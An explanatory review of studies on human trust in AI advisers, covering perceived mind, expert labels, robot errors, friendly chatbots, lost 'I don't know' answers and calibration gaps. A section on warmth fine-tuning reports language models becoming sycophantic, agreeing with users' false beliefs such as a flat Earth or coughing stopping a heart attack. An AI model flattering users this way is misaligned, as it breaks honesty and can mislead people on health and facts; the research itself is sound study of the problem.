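Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and the other ten concerned what psychologists call experience, including happiness, fear and guilt. Participants answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

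On average, people rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 43% said it clearly had no conscious experiences. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 58% of the time. People who rated it more intelligent switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for every extra 10 points. Those who thought it more capable of feeling switched somewhat less often.

The finding about feelings is the less secure of the two. It only just passed an ordinary significance test (p = .042), and Colombatto and colleagues had added participants after the results from the first 200 were inconclusive, which makes such tests less reliable. They therefore also ran Bayesian analyses, which compare how well rival hypotheses predict the data. These supported both findings and gave strong evidence against the idea that people take more advice from a chatbot they think is conscious.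 The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of it. Scott-Sharoni's participants had a similar gap between what they liked and what they did. Colombatto and colleagues cite other research in which human-likeness affected what people said about trust more than what they did, and studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more if the cars had features such as a name and a voice. Those studies may be weak evidence of whether the passengers would obey.

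Asking about trust is still useful if the question is specific enough. Participants' ratings of their trust in ChatGPT's advice on this quiz correlated with switching at 0.58, compared with 0.41 for their trust in its advice in general.

These people may not have trusted ChatGPT too much. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants had been right 62.7% of the time before they saw it. Each question had only two options, so when the average participant disagreed with the advice, switching was about as likely to make the answer wrong as right. People switched on about 9 of the 40 questions and ended with 63.1% correct, which is no detectable improvement. Anyone who switched because they thought ChatGPT knew more than they did was mistaken about the advice they saw. But they believed it came from ChatGPT, which would probably have given better answers about national populations than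 another quiz participant.

Participants who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it more, and people switched about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first. The quiz did not show them which answers were right, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

These findings are correlational, because Colombatto and colleagues did not manipulate how intelligent ChatGPT seemed. People who had just switched a lot might have rated ChatGPT as intelligent to justify switching. This is less likely because about half of the participants gave their ratings before the quiz and half afterwards, and the averages were similar.

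People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice on factual questions. Frequent users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa took more of its advice. How often people used chatbots like ChatGPT had no detectable relation to how conscious they thought it was or how much of its advice they took. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health.

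*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* controlled how its chatbots behaved, which the quiz did not, but it measured only people's impressions. It instructed chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show more or less of certain traits in conversations about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The 58 people mentioned earlier met chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Another 57 met chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). The table shows how much ratings on 7-point scales changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

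| Trait in the chatbot's instructions | How human it seemed | Trust | How competent it seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | no detectable change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no detectable change | no detectable change |

A chatbot that shared people's feelings seemed more human to them but didn't gain their trust. One that understood them gained some trust, possibly because it also seemed more competent. Similarly, in the population quiz, people followed ChatGPT more if they believed it could think, but not if they believed it could feel.

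The empathy instructions worked poorly, however. Telling a chatbot to show more understanding raised participants' ratings of its understanding by only 0.31 points, less than the 0.46 points gained by telling it to share their feelings. Participants evidently didn't distinguish clearly between the two kinds of empathy. The warmth instructions listed trustworthiness among the traits of a warm chatbot, so some of the small gain in trust from warmth may have come from that word.

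The conversations about health and relationships partly test whether feelings matter more for personal advice. People who talked with chatbots of varying warmth and competence found them more human on these topics than on biology and history (4.09 against 3.32), but trusted them about equally on both pairs of topics. Each topic had only 12 to 16 of these participants, mostly around 20 years old, so the study could easily have missed a difference in trust. It also measured trust with a single question.

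### Expert labels and job titles

A company can make a machine seem competent by calling it an expert, without changing how it talks. Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust, Warmth, Competence*, asked people to imagine their first day as head of research at a toy factory. They had seven and a half minutes to read staff notes and a machine manual, too little time to take everything in. They then watched videos in which a digital mentor advised them on reconfiguring a production line, repairing a robot arm and making staffing decisions. Each time, the mentor recommended an option with a high risk of failure.

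The researchers introduced the mentor to some people as an expert and to others as a novice. They also varied whether the mentor was a human colleague or an AI. The expert label raised trust, perceived competence, warmth and people's stated willingness to follow the advice. With the other factors set aside, the label explained 23% of the variation in trust, 16% in competence, 11% in warmth and 10% in willingness to follow (partial eta squared). Whether the mentor was human or an AI had no detectable overall effect on any of these four measures.

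This is closer to a test of overtrust than most of the research on style, because the advice was risky and the label gave no information about whether it would work. The study by Krop and colleagues is also small, with 68 people in the analysis spread over eight versions of the mentor. They dropped another version, in which the mentor was dressed as a physician, because fewer than half of the people who saw it recognised a physician. Answers to the three questions about following the advice were only weakly correlated, with a reliability of 0.37 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. People who would follow the mentor on the robot arm were not much more likely to follow it on staffing.

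The label made the mentor seem warmer and more competent, and a statistical model suggested that the mentor seemed warmer because it seemed more competent.

Labels also complicate older research on whether people prefer advice from humans or from algorithms. Krop and colleagues point out that one well-known study offered participants a choice between an "algorithm" and a "qualified person", so only the human was described as qualified. They also cite Hou and Jung, who reviewed such studies and found that people preferred an algorithm's advice only when researchers had presented the algorithm as qualified. When Hou and Jung varied both labels in their own experiment, the expert label cancelled out the effect of calling the adviser human or machine.

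Companies choose such labels for real products. Yanit's *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* gives the example of two AI therapy services, Wysa and JoBot, which do nearly the same things, although one company calls its product a "coach" and the other a "psychologist". Another pair of companies sell a "medical assistant" and an "AI Doctor". If a label doesn't reflect a difference in ability, any extra trust it produces is unearned.

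Earlier research that Yanit reviews suggests that higher-status titles do influence people. In Jeon's 2022 experiments, an AI with a higher-status title seemed more expert, and people were more willing to follow its recommendations. It also seemed more likeable, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people were responding to its competence or its warmth.

Yanit's own experiments, with about 300 people each, suggest that a grand title can make people less willing to use an AI for a critical task. People were more willing to use an AI with a title like "manager" or "teacher" than one called an "assistant" for tasks such as running a home, organising work or tutoring. But they preferred the assistant for managing credit, which people in a pretest had rated the most critical of the tasks.

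Yanit suggests that people facing a critical task feel vulnerable and look for a helper, and that they also resent a machine that outranks them. Su's thesis seems to point the other way, since only trust in the chatbot's competence mattered when the risk was high. The two can be reconciled because, in Yanit's statistical model, the assistant did better at credit management by seeming more humanlike and, as a result, more competent. Human-likeness and competence went together in Yanit's study, but not in the experiment with the Gemini chatbots.

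The evidence for the reversal comes from a single scenario, and managing credit differs from tutoring in more than the stakes. People may simply dislike an AI having authority over their borrowing. Being willing to use a service is also different from obeying it, since someone might sign up for an AI assistant and then check everything it does.

### Errors by an expressive robot

Labels and first impressions matter less once a machine starts making obvious mistakes, and people may then judge a humanlike machine more harshly. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with Pepper, the sociable robot from Harris-Watson and colleagues' video study. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory with the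 robot, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with half of them, while with the others it stayed still but said exactly the same things about the tasks.

Each man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't picked. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could then revise the ranking. Pepper spoke sensibly in the first two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the man to repeat himself.

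Once Pepper began making errors, its influence over the men's choices fell by more than half. Self-reported trust dropped sharply whether the robot was expressive or still. Drexel University quotes Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, as concluding that "reliability has to come first".

When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in prefrontal regions of the brain that people use to reason about other minds, which the researchers did not see with the still robot. In exploratory analyses, this activity was associated with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which were associated with lower trust in the robot and less robot influence over the men's decisions. The researchers think oxytocin, better known for its role in bonding, acted here as a warning signal. They interpret the pattern as a response to a breach of social rules, whereas the still robot's errors seemed more like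 glitches.

The interpretation is plausible but may partly reflect the experiment's design, because interrupting someone breaks social rules. Topoglu and colleagues describe the errors as violations of cooperative norms. They did not test whether people also take it personally when an expressive robot politely gets a fact wrong. Brain activity is also uncertain evidence, since the same regions are active in many kinds of thinking.

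The two universities also describe the main result differently. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. According to Drexel University, trust fell with both robots, but lost trust affected the men's choices only when the robot was expressive. The paper's abstract is closer to Drexel's version, because its evidence for an amplifying effect consists of brain activity and links between the brain, hormones and trust.

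Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study, also led by de Visser, in which people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents after seeing them err. The kind of error may explain why the result with Pepper was different, since Pepper was rude as well as wrong. Scott-Sharoni's prisoner's dilemma study fits this explanation, because people turned against a humanlike agent that had treated them badly.

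Neither of Pepper's tasks had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the men became better at telling good advice from bad. It seems wise to ignore a robot that argues illogically. Pepper's errors were easy to notice, but people have much less to alert them when a wrong answer comes in a polite and coherent reply.

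## Friendly advisers that people trusted when they were wrong

People who tried two AI financial advisers in a laboratory were more willing to use the cheerful one, although they made somewhat worse choices after talking to it. For this comparison, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 people interested in investing and analysed the results of 31 in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*

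Takayanagi and colleagues built two advisers on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. They gave the other, which they called conscientious, the opposite traits. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends from established companies. One adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies in separate conversations. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them, then repeated the exercise with the other adviser.

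A financial expert had scored each company from 0 to 3, according to how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, and it averages 0 for someone who ranks at random. For four companies without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared differences in rank}}{10}$$

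so a participant who swaps the expert's top two companies, moving each by one place, scores 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

The average score was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Both scores are poor, and Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. Two groups of 31 people ranking four companies at random would differ by that much about a third of the time. Nobody graded the advice itself, so the scores measure only what participants did after receiving it. The conversations give some reason to think the extroverted adviser's guidance was worse. That adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and the researchers found that it emphasized a company's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks.

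Participants rated their willingness to use the extroverted adviser at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.89 for the conscientious one (p = .005). Emotional trust was almost the same for both overall, and was higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose preferences both advisers had captured reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). The researchers compared seven ratings in two ways, so a single result at p = .034 could easily be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that people wanted to use the extroverted adviser than that they trusted it more.

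People also had trouble recognising good advice. Another 29 participants compared an adviser that tailored its advice to the investor's preferences with one that did not. Their rankings were closer to the expert's after the tailored advice (0.31 against 0.11), but they rated the two advisers almost equally on trust and usefulness. If people can't tell which adviser helps them more, they may choose the one with the more pleasant manner.

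### Wrong answers with other sources a click away

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth on questions whose answers people could look up. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads disease but does not eat people.

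Participants could question the chatbot, click a search button or go to any other website, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. Half of them saw neutral answers, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten to sound friendly, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words, emojis and an offer to explore the subject further. Participants rated the friendly chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

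When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the friendly version. The estimated effect was 0.72 on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use (p = .030), which means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement:

$$e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$$

So someone who would follow half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would follow about two-thirds of the friendly one's. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds. The result is still direct evidence that warmth can increase overreliance, because the researchers counted how often people chose a wrong answer.

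Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, p = .057). The friendly tone may therefore have made people agree more in general. If so, it would reduce underreliance as well as increase overreliance, and whether people ended up better off would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

The researchers call warmth's influence on reliance "indirect" because the tone had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy or how much they checked. Agreement with wrong answers can rise while accuracy stays about the same because each question had four options. A participant who rejected the mosquito could still choose another wrong animal, and the friendly tone may have moved some people from one wrong answer to another.

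Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them held it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that people checked consciously, found that their sources disagreed, and then leaned towards the friendly chatbot without noticing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test each step. For example, the researchers didn't record what people read on other sites, so they can't know who found a conflict.

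People relied too much on the chatbot even when they could check other sources. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots visited fewer sites and agreed with more wrong answers. Those who visited more ordinary websites did not tend to be more accurate, perhaps because people stopped checking as soon as one source supported the chatbot.

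The sample may also understate the problem. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who finished in under five minutes and agreed with the chatbot every time. This sensibly removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who simply trusted the chatbot. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual in other ways.

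A bachelor's thesis at Leiden gives a little support to the idea that warmth matters more to people who are unsure. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) asked 108 people to mark on a slider their views on four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report a boss for misstating expenses. A chatbot then argued for a position about 15 to 20 points away, and participants could move the slider. On average they moved 26% of the way towards the chatbot's position when its wording was warm and 19% when it was neutral, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who had been less confident at the start moved 28% of the way with the warm chatbot and 11% with the neutral one.

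That second gap was significant on its own (p = .031), but not after correcting for the about sixteen comparisons made. Participants rated the chatbot with warm wording no warmer than the neutral one, so it is unclear what would have caused the effect. They did talk to the warm version for longer, typically for three turns instead of one, but people who talked more did not follow the advice more.

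### Ginger and chemotherapy

A conversational style can also make false health claims more credible. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

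People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University report on the study (McVerry, 2026), Liao found it "worrisome" that people trusted even such ridiculous claims more. But the report gives no average ratings, so most participants may still have doubted the ginger claim.

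Liao and Sundar traced the effect to a weakening of the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack judgement. People who hold this belief have a reason to doubt a chatbot's advice about an illness. A reply that seems to respond to their own question makes the chatbot seem less like a machine, so they doubt it less. Distrust of machines was not a good reason to reject the claim about ginger, which is false regardless of its source, but it may have protected some people.

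The researchers also varied how people could check the information. Some participants had no way to check it, while others saw an icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before continuing. Nearly half of the third group clicked. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who used the button.

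People who choose to check a claim may already doubt it, so comparing them with those who didn't check could exaggerate the benefit. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry does not report its effect separately. Checking seems to have worked better here than in the search experiment, possibly because one click gave people a verdict on the claim and they didn't have to find sources and decide between them.

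The experiment measured how credible people found the answers, and nobody had to choose a treatment. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more inclined to believe both. Either effect would be dangerous for a patient whose chatbot is wrong about chemotherapy.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

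In the search experiment, the researchers gave the friendly and neutral chatbots the same mistakes. In real products, making a chatbot friendlier may also cause it to make more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found this effect in five language models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

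They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the model and the questions.

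| Question set | What it tests | Average rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General factual knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets, lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

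The models made more errors when the user's message was more personal. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points.

The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users' false beliefs. When a question included a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026) describes a more dangerous case, in which most models dismiss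 the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in errors. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Further training alone did not explain the increase either. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

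It is less clear which part of warmth causes the harm. The warm style included empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and validating language. A model that learns to validate users' feelings may also start to validate their beliefs. If so, developers might be able to remove most of the harm while keeping the friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

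These experiments show how a company could unintentionally make a product warmer but less accurate. It could train a general model to sound caring and find that it still did well on standard tests. Four of the five warm models matched their originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, while the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. All five matched their originals on tests of refusing harmful requests. Most of the warm models therefore kept their ability to answer hard questions but were more likely to give a wrong answer in conversation.

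Companies already sell chatbots in a similar style. Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance, and OpenAI has trained its models to be "empathetic". Ibrahim and colleagues also note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had made the chatbot more sycophantic. They expect many developers of companion apps to use fine-tuning methods like theirs. But commercial training can be more sophisticated, and the five models date from 2024, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in today's chatbots.

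The two dangers of warmth multiply. If a person asks a chatbot many questions, then

$$\text{share of questions with wrong advice followed} = \text{error rate} \times \text{overreliance}$$

Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a user follows half of those wrong answers, or 10. If training the chatbot to be warm adds 7 errors and the user now follows two-thirds of the wrong answers, the number followed rises to 18. The example is invented, and its increases come from Ibrahim and colleagues and the search experiment, which used different models and questions, so 18 is not a prediction. Neither study tested whether people act on advice from a warmth-trained chatbot.

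Sycophantic errors are also hard to detect in experiments on reliance. A user who already believes that coughing stops heart attacks doesn't change their mind when a chatbot agrees. An experiment that measures influence by counting how often users change their answers would record none, even though a more accurate chatbot might have corrected a dangerous mistake.

### Did people mistake warmth for competence?

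Takayanagi and colleagues found no sign that their participants preferred the extroverted adviser because it seemed more knowledgeable. Participants rated its knowledge at 6.08 out of 7 and the conscientious adviser's at 5.96, a difference well within chance. Among those whose preferences both advisers had captured, both averaged 6.00. A friendly manner might still mislead people in other cases by making a chatbot seem more able. In the experiment with Gemini chatbots, the warmest version scored slightly higher for competence than the coldest one.

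The evidence is limited because each participant answered only one question about knowledge, and most gave scores near the top of the scale. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. An adviser that leaves out the drawbacks can sound more confident, and people may have been drawn to that confidence rather than its friendliness. The researchers changed five personality traits at once, so they can't separate the effects of confidence and friendliness.

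Liao and Sundar's result is also ambiguous. Their definition of the negative machine heuristic includes a belief about ability (that machines can't make subjective judgements) and one about emotional understanding (that machines can't detect emotions). A chatbot's conversational style could weaken either belief. If it led people to think the chatbot had better judgement, it worked partly by making the chatbot seem more competent.

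In the search experiment, participants' agreement with the chatbot was more closely related to their beliefs about its ability than to its tone. After each question, they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. A one standard deviation increase in rated difficulty went with an 85% fall in the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, whereas changing from the neutral to the friendly chatbot doubled those odds. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also rejected more of its right answers. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer. Even so, this experiment is the best behavioural evidence against friendly chatbots, and it does not show that warmth matters more than perceived competence.

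### Why neutral or robotic agents did better elsewhere

The search experiment seems to conflict with the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which a plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in experts the most. The assistants in both experiments expressed warmth in much the same way, and participants noticed the difference in warmth both times, so a failure to notice it can't explain the conflict.

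The two experiments conflict much less if one compares only decisions. The flood experiment found no effect of tone on decisions, but it could have missed a modest one. For example, if warmth raised the odds of siding with a chatbot by 40%, about 65% of the people who first approved the flood budget would have switched after talking to a warm assistant, compared with 57% after talking to a neutral one. Both experiments are compatible with an effect of that size.

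The tasks may account for the rest. Participants in the flood experiment could not look up more information, so they may have concentrated on the assistant's arguments. Participants in the search experiment often had to choose between sources that disagreed, and a friendly tone could sway a close choice even though it gives no information about which source is right.

In the Georgia Tech results, people followed robotic agents more than humanlike ones, even though they preferred the humanlike agent, so the finding depends partly on what researchers measured. Takayanagi and colleagues measured willingness to use a financial adviser, and Liao and Sundar measured belief in a health claim. Both measures are closer to preference than to following advice, so their results don't contradict the Georgia Tech finding. Only the search experiment does, because it also counted how often people chose the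 machine's answer.

One difference is that Georgia Tech's trivia players gave their own answers before they saw the agent's, so accepting its answer meant giving up their own. In the search experiment, people saw the chatbot's answer first and could accept it without admitting a mistake. Oleksa's participants also committed to an answer first, and warm wording had no clear effect on them. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because people in the earlier Leiden quiz also answered first and still changed their minds more often when the advice came in a human voice than when it came as text.

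## Chatbots that answer film trivia wrongly, and people who stop saying "I don't know"

In most of the experiments so far, participants had to choose an answer or make a decision. Outside a laboratory, people can also decline to answer, and someone who doesn't know whether two medicines interact is safer saying so than guessing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to suspend judgement.

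Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could consult a chatbot built on Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, and the rest had no chatbot. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on online text would probably make something up.

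The chatbot answered live in the first experiment, but about 10% of requests failed. In the other four experiments, participants saw one of three recorded answers to each question. The recorded answers for the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Each included a convincing detail, such as the claim that the crocodile suited the film's Egyptian setting. The correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin. Anyone who saw all three answers would have known that at least two were wrong, but each request produced only one.

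### Three results from different experiments

Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are correct, but they come from different groups of people.

The fall from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b, a replication with 310 people. In Study 1a, which used the live chatbot, the fall was from 36% to 6%. The accuracy figures pool Studies 2 to 4, while the confidence figures come from Study 2, the only experiment that asked people how sure they were. Both cover only participants who earned no money for correct answers. Among those participants in Study 2, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged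 people to guess.

People also rated their confidence after declining to answer, which probably lowered the average in the group without a chatbot, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if every rating given after declining were zero, the average for the remaining answers would have been about 36, less than half the average for people with the chatbot.

Studies 3 and 4, with 843 and 853 people, show in more detail what people did when they stopped saying "I don't know". In Study 3, participants could request the chatbot's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically beside every question. In both studies, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

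| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Chatbot | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, advice on request | No | No | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| | No | Yes | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| | Yes | No | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| | Yes | Yes | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |
| Study 4, advice displayed | No | No | 27.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| | No | Yes | 7.2% | 1.2% | 91.6% |
| | Yes | No | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% |
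| | Yes | Yes | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 3, the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by about 30 points and the share of right answers by 17. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident but wrong suggestion.

The scoring may exaggerate this loss of knowledge. The researchers accepted "a car" as a correct answer about Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle in another film. Someone without the chatbot could therefore score by guessing "a car", while someone who copied the chatbot's more specific "Fiat 500" got it wrong, because Monica drives a Toyota Aygo.

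The recorded advice was also occasionally right. One of the three answers about the turtle was "green", which is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another answer described a football team's uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the list accepts "white". A person who copied every recorded answer would have averaged between 6% and 11% correct, depending on how the researchers scored the uniform. Unpaid participants with the chatbot averaged between 7% and 11% in the three experiments, which is close to what they would have got by copying everything.

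### Requested advice, displayed advice and rewards

People were about equally unlikely to suspend judgement whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. This is unsurprising, because unpaid participants in Study 3 requested it for an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to merely having access to AI advice, but most of these people had seen the AI's answer. The experiments don't show what happens when a chatbot is available but people don't use it.

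Payment made people somewhat more careful. Paid participants in Study 3 requested advice for 4.5 questions and got more answers right than unpaid participants who had the chatbot, possibly just because they asked less often. Accuracy also doubled with payment in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice, so some people must have rejected advice they would otherwise have followed.

The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. If payment had led many people to do so, it should also have raised accuracy among those without the chatbot. It did in Study 2, from 28% to 33% correct, but not in Studies 3 and 4.

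Even the paid participants answered far too often for their own good. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, the payment rule gives an expected gain in cents of

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Under this rule, the average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the chatbot and 36 cents with it. Declining all six would have cost nothing.

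Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that the chatbot would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. In Study 3, payment raised "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why a ready answer makes people answer

People usually have some sense of how sure they are, and they answer when it passes a threshold. They tend to raise that threshold when mistakes matter more. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers the threshold. On their account, a specific, well-formed sentence sounds like something a knowledgeable source would write, so people treat it as evidence of knowledge and stop asking themselves how much they know.

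However, the chatbot may not have lowered people's threshold for answering. In Study 2, average confidence among paid participants was 38 out of 100 without the chatbot and 74 with it. Under the payment rule, anyone more than 50% sure should answer, so someone who is 74% sure should too. People may have kept their usual threshold but badly overestimated their chances of being right. If the threshold had dropped, people with the chatbot would have answered at confidence levels where others declined, but Marcoccia and colleagues don't report that comparison.

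If people have lowered their threshold for answering, reminding them of the consequences of mistakes should help. It should help less if they are wrongly sure of the answer, because they don't expect to be wrong. The modest effect of payment fits the second explanation slightly better, although larger rewards might have done more.

Fluency is a possible explanation for the results, but none of the five experiments varied how fluent the answers were. Marcoccia and colleagues also mention trust in AI and a sense of having less to lose by committing to an answer as possible causes. Participants did not rate how competent or warm the chatbot seemed. The recorded answers were short and plain, with no greetings or sympathy, so people can follow wrong advice even without friendly wording.

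Research on advice usually finds the opposite problem. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to their advisers'. The results may differ because people who can't answer a trivia question, such as what is on the bow of a pirate ship, have little judgement of their own to rely on. Participants in the Milan study also took too little account of their advisers' characteristics, which could lead people to rely too little on a good adviser and too much on a bad one.

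### Length and stated certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the wording of answers. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

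People's estimates matched the models' accuracy less well than the internal confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. With GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The researchers also found a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination with a score called AUC:

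$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's ratings scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the reader. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers as calling this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

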